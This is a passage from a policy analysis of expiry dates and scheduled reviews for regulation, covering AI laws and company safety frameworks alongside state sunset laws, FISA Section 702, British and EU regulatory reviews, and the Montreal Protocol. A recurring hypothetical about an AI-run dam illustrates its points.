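Several American federal proposals have put end dates on relief from regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz's September 2025 bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hinder them. Under both proposals, the ordinary rules return if nobody renews the exemption. This default is more cautious than Utah's, in which the rules expire. It still encourages the lobbying that Kysar describes for expiring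 tax breaks.

### Voluntary commitments and company frameworks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document calls for four layers of checks: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

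Mascellino mentions no end date and no deadline for revising the four layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. A company could therefore skip the meetings without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, is also voluntary but more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if they have reason to believe that a framework, or their adherence to it, has become inadequate. Each company judges for itself whether this condition has been met.

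Signing the code has some legal weight because the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting fines, which for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After the Omnibus, the Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate and monitor "regularly" whether they achieve their objectives, though the Act doesn't define "regularly".

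California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review their safety frameworks at least once a year because their revenues exceed its threshold. Before that, the companies set their own schedules. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version 16 months later, in April 2025. The second version commits the company to a review at least once a year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, about eight months apart on average. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and first replaced it 13 months later, but had revised it four times by February 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have therefore revised their frameworks more than once a year on average, which is more often than the law requires them to review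 them.

Revisions can weaken a framework as well as strengthen it. In the February 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. From January 2027, New York will require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification. The developer won't need approval from a regulator or from anyone its models might harm.

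## Do expiry dates make lawmakers reconsider, or do they renew by habit?

Utah's legislature could renew its AI Policy Act before July 2027 without reconsidering it. The case for end dates depends on how often lawmakers renew rules this way. In the ten-year example of the limit on gate speed, the company would refuse a trial if it thought the chance of renewal without reconsideration was above about 72%.

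No AI safety rule has a long enough record of renewals to estimate how likely lawmakers are to reconsider a rule at its expiry date rather than renew it by habit. Some older rules and powers do, including duties on cheap imports, Canadian overrides of constitutional rights, American surveillance powers, and the rules and powers of American state agencies.

### State agencies with closing dates

Colorado passed the first sunset law for state agencies in 1976. Common Cause, a campaigning organisation, promoted the idea, and it spread quickly. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a Common Cause survey, counted 35 states with sunset laws. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) put the total at 36. Most states began with regulatory agencies, such as the boards that license an occupation.

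In Texas, each agency comes up for review every 12 years, and the review has four steps:

1. The agency evaluates itself.
2. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, most of whose members are legislators, study the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it.
3. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, change or abolish the agency.
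4. The legislature passes a bill to keep the agency, and the governor accepts it. Otherwise the agency has a year to wind up its work.

McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (1994) points out that the process also lets an agency's critics raise issues that its allies could normally block in committee. According to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun*, the commission reviewed 13 bodies in the 2024–2025 cycle, and the legislature enacted three quarters of the commission's proposed changes to funding and statutes.

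Most agencies survive sunset review. The table combines figures from Stephens and McNeely with a later count from Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015).

| Reviews covered | Bodies reviewed | Share ended |
|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | nearly 1,500 | almost one in five |
| All states with reviews, 1976–1989 | no total given | about 13% |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 21%, or about 11% without Ohio |

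Ohio raises the last figure because it reviews unusually many small boards and temporary committees. Closures also seem to have slowed after the first few years. Daniels reports that states had ended 271 bodies within six years of the first law and 325 by January 1989. If the surveys behind those figures counted the same way, states closed about five times as many bodies in the first six years as in the next seven. McNeely says Texas also closed many of its agencies early on, and that most were minor.

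Counting only closures understates how much legislators reconsidered. In Stephens' survey, legislatures modified about one in three of the agencies they reviewed and recreated fewer than half with little or no change. Legislators who renew an agency without examining it would normally leave it as it was, so the share recreated with little or no change is a rough upper limit on the share renewed without examination. That limit is well below 72%.

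That estimate may be too favourable. It comes from a survey that was answered by the officials who ran the reviews and published by an organisation that had campaigned for them, and it covers only the early years. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a research summary from Erasmus University, however, describes most American sunset legislation of the period as simply "rubber-stamped". Both accounts could be right if many of the modifications were trivial, though some were not. Maryland, for instance, abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and moved the work to a committee under the nursing board.

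Twelve states had given up their reviews by 1990. The small number of closures cannot fully explain this, since two of those states, Illinois and Arkansas, had ended 50 and 28 agencies respectively. Daniels cites an analysis which found that, apart from Illinois, the states that gave up had legislatures with little capacity for the work, typically with part-time members and few professional staff. In Stephens' survey, a review took a median of 500 staff hours, and half of the states complained about the time.

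Weak legislatures had also been among the most eager to adopt sunset laws. Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies tended to adopt sunset laws early, and suggests that professional legislatures had less need of them. A weak legislature wanted more control over the governor's agencies but often lacked the staff to exercise it. Nevada, one of the twelve, restarted sunset reviews in 2011 with a subcommittee that must review each board at least once every ten years, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

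### What the state reviews achieved

In a simple comparison, states with sunset laws spend slightly less than states without them, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, nevertheless concludes from spending and employment data that the laws reduce state spending while increasing the services provided. Because the raw gap is so small, this conclusion depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of sunset laws from other differences between states.

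Waller's explanation of the savings is easier to reconcile with the closure figures. They seem to come from legislators supervising officials more closely, not from closing obsolete agencies, and the savings are largest in states that review every agency.

Estimates for single states look more impressive. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study's estimate that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews over 27 years. The Knee Center gives a ratio of 17 to one since 1985. Neither figure shows what the legislature would have cut without a closing date.

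Baugus and Bose suggest why legislatures keep a process that closes so few agencies. Once a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and the agency drifts towards what the governor wants. The legislature can threaten to withhold money, but the agency usually sits inside a large department, and few people would believe a threat to defund the whole department over one agency. A closing date lets the legislature single out the agency, so the governor and the agency's supporters have to negotiate if they want it to survive. Texas, for example, let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators favoured.

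Baugus and Bose found only weak evidence for their expectation that legislators used the reviews mainly to extract donations and favours. In 21 of the 25 states with available information, for example, the legislature's leaders took no part in the process. But Baugus and Bose did not measure donations or lobbying around review dates, so they could not rule this out.

Under their bargaining account, a regulator can have real influence even with a high renewal rate. A regulator that renews nine out of ten AI permissions may still get safety changes from all ten companies if each believes it could be the one refused.

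*An Iridescent Sunset*, a 2025 article by Quandt and Jones, makes a much larger claim, based on an analysis of state economies from 1963 to 2022. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law is associated with a rise in real gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years.

The main method, described in the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in output in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that had not. The difference measures the law's effect only if output in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace.

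A gain of 27% over ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. American GDP per person grew by only about 2% a year over the period studied, so a sunset law would have had to more than double a state's growth for a decade. Sunset review seems to change far too little for that. The Knee Center reports savings of $1.1 billion in Texas since 1985, which is less than $40 per Texan. Removing a harmful rule can add more to the economy than it saves the state budget, but most of the agencies that closed were minor, so the added benefit could hardly make up the difference.

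The comparison may also mislead. Nearly all the adopting states acted between 1976 and 1981, as oil prices soared. They included Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, all large energy producers. Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, which Daniels lists among the states without a law, depended heavily on manufacturing and suffered badly in the recession of the early 1980s. The later fall in oil prices would also fit Quandt's finding that the gains taper off about five years after adoption.

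Quandt acknowledges that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when the analysis excludes states without a good match, and that the largest estimates depend on a subset of states. Some groups of adopters show negative effects. The 27% figure is therefore not a credible estimate of a typical sunset law's effect. Quandt is also research director at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on government accountability, though Quandt and Jones have published their data and code so others can check the work.

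Their result for Tennessee is more modest. Since 1991 the state's administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. Output per person rose roughly $3,000 above that of a "synthetic" Tennessee, a weighted mix of other states built to resemble it. This is a single case, and the equivalent results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive.

### Import duties and overrides of rights

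Reviews of antidumping duties address a narrower question than state reviews of whether an agency is still useful, and they show how much the answer can depend on the question's wording. A country may impose these duties when foreign firms injure domestic producers by selling goods there at unfairly low prices, a practice known as dumping. Under the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, each duty must end after five years unless the authorities find that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. The duty can stay in force while they decide.

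In the European Union, domestic producers normally have to request a review of an anti-dumping duty at least three months before it ends. The US Department of Commerce opens each review itself but revokes the duty if no American producer responds. Both systems remove duties that no domestic producer tries to keep.

When producers do respond, the result is much more predictable. Statistics in a dispute that Argentina brought to the World Trade Organization (WTO) showed that Commerce had found dumping likely to continue or recur in every review in which American producers took part. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2004 that those figures alone did not prove that Commerce was deciding mechanically. A separate agency, the International Trade Commission, judges whether injury is likely, and it has let some duties end.

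The criteria help explain the pattern. Under guidance from 1998, Commerce normally finds that dumping is likely if, while the duty was in force, dumping continued, imports stopped altogether, or dumping stopped but imports fell sharply. The main way for exporters to avoid this finding is to stop dumping while selling about as much as before, which is difficult once a duty has raised their prices.

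An AI safety review could have the same flaw. If the reservoir's regulator treats three years without a flood as proof that the ceiling of 100 works, and a flood as proof that the valley needs a ceiling, no evidence could lead the regulator to remove the ceiling. An expiring permission can have the opposite bias if the company cites a clean record as proof that the AI is safe and blames any accident on the weather.

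Canada uses expiry to limit a power that many people consider dangerous. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration ends after five years unless the legislature makes it again. Because legislatures normally cannot sit for more than five years, voters get an election before each renewal.

Quebec's use of the override power gives evidence of both reconsideration and habitual renewal. In 1988 it overrode freedom of expression to require that outdoor commercial signs be in French only. In 1993, as the override neared its end, a United Nations committee found that the ban violated freedom of expression. Instead of renewing the override, the province passed a law allowing other languages as long as French was predominant.

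In 2024, by contrast, Quebec renewed the override that protects its ban on religious symbols for teachers, police officers and some other public employees, and left the ban unchanged. The governing party had won a larger majority in the 2022 election, so the renewal may reflect what most voters wanted. The province has also renewed overrides in several pension laws with little public debate. In each of these cases, the majority that benefits from the override can renew it without the consent of the minority whose rights are at stake.

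### American surveillance powers

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress created new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Between December 2009 and May 2011, it voted four times to extend the other two and a related power from 2004, without changing their terms.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of these provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provisions next expired, in June 2015, Congress let them lapse for about a day and then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. Four earlier deadlines had passed without public debate about the programme, but by 2015 critics had the leaked evidence and could use the expiry date as leverage.

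Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar history. Since 2008 it has let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who communicate with those targets, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search these messages without a warrant. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal set a new expiry date. Brookings recounts that the Biden administration supported that renewal but opposed an amendment to require a warrant for those searches. The amendment failed on a tied vote in the House.

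The power was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so Congress extended the power to 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with new criminal penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress passed a 45-day extension instead.

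By June, negotiators were moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while Pulte was the choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Trump also opposed any extension without an unrelated election bill, as *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reports. The power expired on 12 June, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called its first meaningful lapse.

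Collection continued anyway because a special court approves the surveillance for up to a year at a time, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court last approved the surveillance in March 2026, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

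Congress could therefore miss the June date with little immediate consequence. In November, with the power only months from actually ending, supporters began rushing to renew it, according to *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the power in the annual defence bill.

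### How renewal becomes a habit

Legislators choose an expiry date years in advance, when they cannot know what else will need their attention. The Texas legislature's regular session lasts only 140 days every two years, and each session must deal with every agency then due to close. Congress left for a two-week recess about three weeks before Section 702's April 2026 deadline without a plan for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026) reported. Trump was meanwhile citing military operations in Iran as a reason to extend the power. When time runs short, renewing the existing text is the easiest way to avoid a lapse.

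Supporters can save more time by attaching the renewal to a bill that has to pass. Congress did this in December 2023, when it extended Section 702 for four months in the defence bill. Any member who wanted to stop the extension had to vote against the whole bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described the same plan for late 2026.

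The plan would also determine which legislators decide. Representative Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter of the power, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office because he expected the new members to produce "a very different 702". The advocacy group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations objected to renewing it through the defence bill. They expected more leverage for privacy protections in the new Congress, according to *No FISA in NDAA* (Demand Progress, 2026). Both sides evidently thought that an early renewal would avoid a fuller reconsideration.

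Short extensions can replace a review altogether. Each one may be sensible, because a few more weeks make little difference and a lapse might do harm. Suppose settling the terms of a rule takes a legislature ten days of work, while an extension takes one. A legislature that looks only at the next deadline will extend the rule each time, and after ten extensions it will have worked ten days without settling the terms. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called the practice a regular ritual. The developers of Ethereum, a blockchain network, similarly kept postponing a deadline they had built into its software.

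Finally, the people who benefit from a rule know when it is up for renewal and prepare. In 70% of the states that Stephens surveyed, public hearings drew an average of 25 people or fewer. A third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals, whose own boards were often under review. When legislators rejected the evaluators' recommendations, the main reason was pressure from professional associations.

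Organised interests can also use a review to change a rule in their own favour. In 1993 the Texas insurance agency came up for review while Governor Ann Richards was trying to reform it, and lobbyists used the review to try to undo some of the changes. Richards called sunset "the lobbyists' full-employment act" and joined other state leaders in trying to abolish it. McNeely adds that agency bills attracted unrelated disputes because the legislature had to pass them. The review of the Public Utility Commission, for example, became a fight over deregulating telephone companies.

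The company that runs the dam's AI could likewise send paid specialists to a hearing, while the people who live below the dam would have to give up an evening to attend.

### Signs of real reconsideration

The renewal rate alone cannot show whether anyone reconsidered, because renewal may be the right decision. If nine permissions in ten deserve renewal, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still have about a 35% chance of renewing ten in a row, and about a 1.5% chance of renewing 40 in a row. An unbroken run is therefore strong evidence of habit only when it is long, and an AI safety specification with a three-year term would take more than a century to come up for renewal 40 times. Observers will have to judge each renewal by how the parties reached it.

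One sign of reconsideration is that the parties have new evidence since the previous decision, such as operating data, an accident report or an independent test. An expiry date doesn't guarantee this, and Kysar argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, would build the evidence into the process by having inspectors general periodically compare a major regulation's actual costs and benefits with what its drafters had expected.

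A deadline can at least give someone leverage to demand evidence. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden secured a deal in April 2026 to declassify the surveillance court's opinion within 15 days of the temporary extension. But the Congressional Research Service found no sign in late June that the government had published the court's March order, and the order was still unpublished in early December. Such a deal is much weaker than one that requires the evidence to be released before the vote.

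Amended terms are another sign of reconsideration, if the changes respond to what the parties have learned. Quebec's 1993 law on signs and the 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records both meet this condition. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 is less clear. Congress wrote into law the procedures that the FBI had already created for approving searches of Americans' data. The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Because the procedures predated the renewal, it may have preserved an improvement more than caused one. The Texas dispute over telephone companies shows that changes can also come from unrelated bargaining.

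Recorded reasons help outsiders judge whether the evidence influenced the decision. Giving reasons can also become routine, as at the US Commerce Department, which publishes an explanation whenever it finds that dumping is likely to continue. Reasons are more informative if the parties state, before seeing the evidence, which findings would lead them to tighten, relax or end the rule, because outsiders can then check whether they kept to those criteria. A separate vote on the rule also makes it easier to see who supported the renewal and why.

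An unchanged renewal can meet these standards. Suppose the reservoir parties agree in 2028 to lower the ceiling if any day's inflow exceeds 8 units, and to reopen the question of risk if most residents ask for a lower limit. An independent engineer reports in mid-2029 that the highest daily inflow was 6 units, and a survey finds that most residents still accept a ceiling of 100. The parties publish both findings and renew the ceiling for three years with the same wording.

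## Do scheduled reviews happen when nothing expires?

Britain, the European Union and the United States have long required reviews of ordinary regulations. Like most AI laws, these regulations stay in force if the review never happens. Officials have missed most of the deadlines that auditors and researchers have checked, and the reviews that do take place often change nothing. Scheduled votes and conferences do produce a decision, but it is usually to leave things as they are. The main exception is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members have repeatedly tightened its limits.

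### Reviews of British regulations

Under the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*, a minister who makes regulations that affect businesses must normally either include a duty to review them or publish a statement that a review would be inappropriate, for instance because the economic effect is too small to justify one. The first report is due within five years, and later reports at most five years apart. Each must assess whether the regulation has met its objectives, whether those objectives are still appropriate, and whether a less onerous rule could meet them. The Act exempts regulations that will end within five years, so in effect an early expiry date can replace a review.

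Government guidance had asked for such reviews since 2010, with little effect. The National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016) reports that, for 83 regulatory decisions made in 2011, departments had completed only two independently assessed reviews by 2016 and scheduled five more.

The legal duty has not made departments punctual either. Gibson and Kenche (2023) report in *Are regulations achieving their objectives* that departments had completed less than 40% of reviews on time since 2018. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the quality of the reviews. The record on environmental law is worse. According to the Office for Environmental Protection's *Government consistently failing to complete Post Implementation Reviews of environmental laws*, the environment department, Defra, had missed the deadline for all 49 reviews that had fallen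 due. It published one report more than four years late.

Gibson and Kenche argue that ministers get little credit for reviewing an old rule and may expose a mistake by doing so. Missing a review deadline has no direct legal consequence. A business could ask a court to intervene, but few have both the incentive and the money.

In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee tried publicity by listing 85 overdue reviews by department in *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). Gibson also wrote to the senior officials of the eight departments with the most overdue reviews. The total had fallen to 47 by December and was still 47 in May 2026, and Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, put it at 40 in November.

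The transport department shows why progress slowed. It cleared 26 of its 36 overdue reviews within about three months of the league table, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against departments evaluation commitments* (2025). Between May and November 2026 it cleared seven of the remaining nine, but four others passed their deadlines, so it still had six overdue. Publicity seems to have helped departments to clear old reviews but not to finish new ones on time, even though they receive a reminder 12 months ahead. Publicity may not explain all of the early fall, because the government was also looking for ways to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%.

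About a third of completed reviews recommend revising the regulation, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024). If departments complete fewer than 40% of reviews on time, fewer than one regulation in seven gets an on-time review that recommends a change. Even fewer regulations are then changed. The committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which the department did nothing despite good evidence for an amendment.

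Sometimes a government decides to change a rule before it has finished reviewing it. In February 2021 the government decided to raise the charge for a plastic carrier bag from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops. It completed its review of the 5p charge three months later, and the committee rated that review not fit for purpose.

### Evaluations of European Union law

European legislators use review clauses even more often. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined the work of four European Commission departments. It found review clauses in 32 of 34 laws that these departments had initiated and that were adopted between 2014 and 2016. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a definition of a review clause, so it was often unclear what the Commission had to produce.

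The auditors checked the timing of 85 reviews and found that 69 (81%) were late. The average delay was just over a year overall and about 16 months for full evaluations. The Commission rarely explained these delays to the Parliament or the Council.

Some of the delay had reasonable causes. Member states were often late in applying a law or reporting on it, and under the Commission's guidelines an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. A review held on schedule can therefore come too early to be useful, and this may happen with the AI Act's first four-yearly evaluation.

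The Commission was better at drawing conclusions, stating a clear outcome or next steps in 79 of 88 completed reviews. The auditors did not count how many of these led to a change in the law, and none of the four departments routinely reported on what happened afterwards. Of 77 reports, the Parliament reacted to only 17 and the Council to only 27 within six months of receiving them, although either could have used a report later.

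Ignoring a review can have serious consequences. In November 2013 the European Commission acknowledged in a review that its vehicle emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more than the legal limit. Two months later it published an analysis to support a new proposal on vehicle emissions, but the analysis did not take this finding into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal over diesel emissions broke in September 2015.

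The Commission has done better with a rule that sets no date. Under its "evaluate first" principle, officials who want to revise a law must first evaluate the existing one. The auditors put compliance at 50% in 2016 and 75% in 2017, and Gibson and Kenche put it at 72% in 2021 and almost 90% in 2022. The principle probably works because officials need the evaluation to get the revision they want.

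But it does nothing for a law that nobody in the Commission wants to revise. Officials may also evaluate a law while analysing their new proposal, when they may already have decided what to do. The auditors found two completed cases of this, and in both the timing made the evaluation less useful.

### Ten-year reviews in the United States

Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review, within ten years of publication, any rule with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints the public has made, and how far technology and economic conditions have changed.

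Michael See (2006), in *Willful Blindness*, read all 309 final rules that three federal departments and the Small Business Administration issued in 1993. The agencies had identified 37 of them as having the kind of impact that triggers a section 610 review, but by 2005 they had not published notice of a review for any of them.

Agencies have a possible defence, because the Act does not make clear whether amending a rule restarts the ten-year clock. An AI developer could use the same argument. If it amends one paragraph of its safety framework every year, it might never have to reconsider the whole document.

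See followed up 154 reviews that agencies had announced between 1997 and 2005. Of these, 97 led to no new rule. Agencies increased the burden on small organisations after 26 and reduced it after 15. The other 16 had no effect, had an unclear effect or were listed by mistake. See, who was then a lawyer for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, counts the increases as failures because Congress had wanted lighter rules. But a review of a safety rule can properly end in a tighter one. About 27% of the reviews changed the burden in either direction, which is not far below the share of British reviews that recommend a revision.

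Later evidence is similar. The American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed, or was reviewing, 46 rules since 1997, compared with 388 completed actions affecting small organisations since 1998. These figures give a completion rate of 12%, but the true rate is higher if some of the 388 actions did not require a review. According to the Mercatus Center, the US health department could identify only three regulations in a decade that it had finalised in response to section 610 reviews.

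The American Action Forum, a think tank, also found that agencies placed only about 8.5% of their active rules in the category that triggers a review. The Act does not define that category precisely, and agencies have a reason to keep rules out of it because each rule they include means more work later. If an AI law required reviews only for "high-impact" systems and let developers classify their own, developers would have the same reason to keep systems out of that category.

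### Votes on a constitutional convention

Fourteen American states go further than a review clause. Their constitutions require officials to ask voters at fixed intervals, usually every 10 or 20 years, whether to call a convention to revise the constitution.

In US states that must periodically ask voters whether to call a constitutional convention, the question nearly always reaches the ballot on time. The exception is Oklahoma, whose constitution requires a vote at least every 20 years. Its legislature last held one in 1970 and has faced no penalty.

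Rhode Island's voters agreed to a constitutional convention in 1984, and it met in 1986. Between 1985 and 2024, states held more than 30 scheduled votes on whether to call a convention, but none led to one. New Yorkers rejected a convention by more than four to one in 2017.

Two of the defeats depended on rules that gave skipping the question the same effect as voting no. In Hawaii in 1996, about 164,000 people voted yes, 160,000 voted no and 45,000 left the question blank. The state's supreme court held that the blank ballots counted towards the total, so the yes votes fell short of a majority. In Maryland in 2010, about 54% of those who answered the question said yes, but the constitution requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election.

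Habit may not explain these results. A convention can reopen every part of a constitution, so anyone who values one provision has a reason to vote no. Legislatures can also propose individual amendments between convention votes. Similarly, the residents below the dam might vote against reopening their whole agreement because they fear losing the ceiling altogether, but vote to lower the ceiling to 95 if that were a separate question.

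### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members have held a review conference roughly every five years since 1975. The only long delay was during the pandemic, which pushed the 2020 conference to 2022. Four of the ten conferences through 2022 produced an agreed final declaration reviewing the treaty, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010.

The treaty's initial 25-year term was ending in 1995, so that year's conference also had to decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The members extended it indefinitely without a vote. In the same package, countries without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in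 1996, but it has never taken effect.

After 1995, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer had to decide whether it would continue. They kept bargaining, and agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010. But the countries with nuclear weapons could leave many of those promises unfulfilled without risking the treaty's legal force.

The 2015 conference failed when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft text on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document, objecting to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The members scheduled the next conference for April and May 2026. A review conference cannot change the treaty's text. That requires a separate and much harder amendment procedure, which the members have never completed.

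### How the Montreal Protocol keeps changing

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They knew that the science was incomplete, so they built a recurring process into the treaty:

1. At least every four years, expert panels report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion, and the available substitutes and their costs.
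2. The members use these reports to assess whether the treaty's limits are adequate.
3. They can then "adjust" the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every member, normally six months after formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

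The panels have reported in every cycle, and the members have acted on what they learned. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They adopted adjustments at six meetings between 1990 and 2007.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This division suits a safety specification. The reservoir parties could allow a quick decision to change the ceiling from 100 to 95, but require everyone's consent for a new type of rule.

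The ozone treaty also had advantages that no review procedure can provide. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they found substitutes. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones comply, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and AI developers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk.

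### Why some reviews lead to action

| Review | Expert body | Who decides what to do | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British regulations | Checks reviews that departments write | The department responsible, sometimes with Parliament | The regulation continues |
| EU laws | Checks the Commission's full evaluations | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and Council decide | The law continues |
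| US section 610 | None required | The agency that made the rule | The rule continues |
| State convention votes | None in most states | Voters | The constitution continues |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None that reviews the whole treaty | Members, by consensus in practice | The treaty continues |
| Montreal Protocol | Panels write the assessments | Members, by two-thirds vote if consensus fails | The existing limits continue |

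The last column is the same in every row, so expiry isn't essential to an effective review. Australia offers further evidence. Gibson and Kenche report that Australian departments complete close to 100% of required reviews because the prime minister chases ministers who are late and the government publishes a list of missing reviews. The target is also easier to meet because Australia requires reviews of fewer rules, mainly those with a substantial or widespread effect on the economy.

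Who writes the review probably matters more. British departments and American agencies assess their own rules, usually while working on newer policies. The Montreal panels exist to produce their reports, and their members have no political reason to defend the current limits.

The voting rule matters too, but a majority vote is most useful when its result is binding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences can also decide by a two-thirds vote under their rules of procedure, yet members have always sought consensus on the final document. Outvoting Russia in 2022 would have produced a declaration that Russia could ignore. A Montreal Protocol adjustment, by contrast, binds the countries that lose the vote, so a country that holds out risks getting terms it had no part in shaping. The Protocol's members have adopted every adjustment by consensus.

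Someone must also be required to respond to a review's findings. The Regulatory Policy Committee wants every review that recommends a change to name an accountable team or official, set a timetable and include a way to track progress. The European auditors found that the Commission sent its reports to legislators who had no duty to reply, a problem these requirements would address.

Attempts to penalize missed reviews have struggled with the number of rules involved. In January 2021 the US health department issued a rule under which many of its regulations would have expired if it failed to review them in time. The department withdrew the rule before any regulation had expired under it (HHS 2022). In Britain, a 2022 bill would have ended all retained EU law by December 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. Officials first counted about 2,400 laws and later almost 4,000. In May 2023 the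 government dropped the general deadline and limited the bill to about 600 laws that it already intended to revoke. An AI regulator with a few dozen specifications could more credibly threaten to let them expire.

*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposes that costly British regulations be reviewed after ten years to decide whether they continue or end. It also proposes reviewing major measures within five years, but the law already requires this for most business regulations, and repeating the duty would achieve little without a stronger reason to comply.

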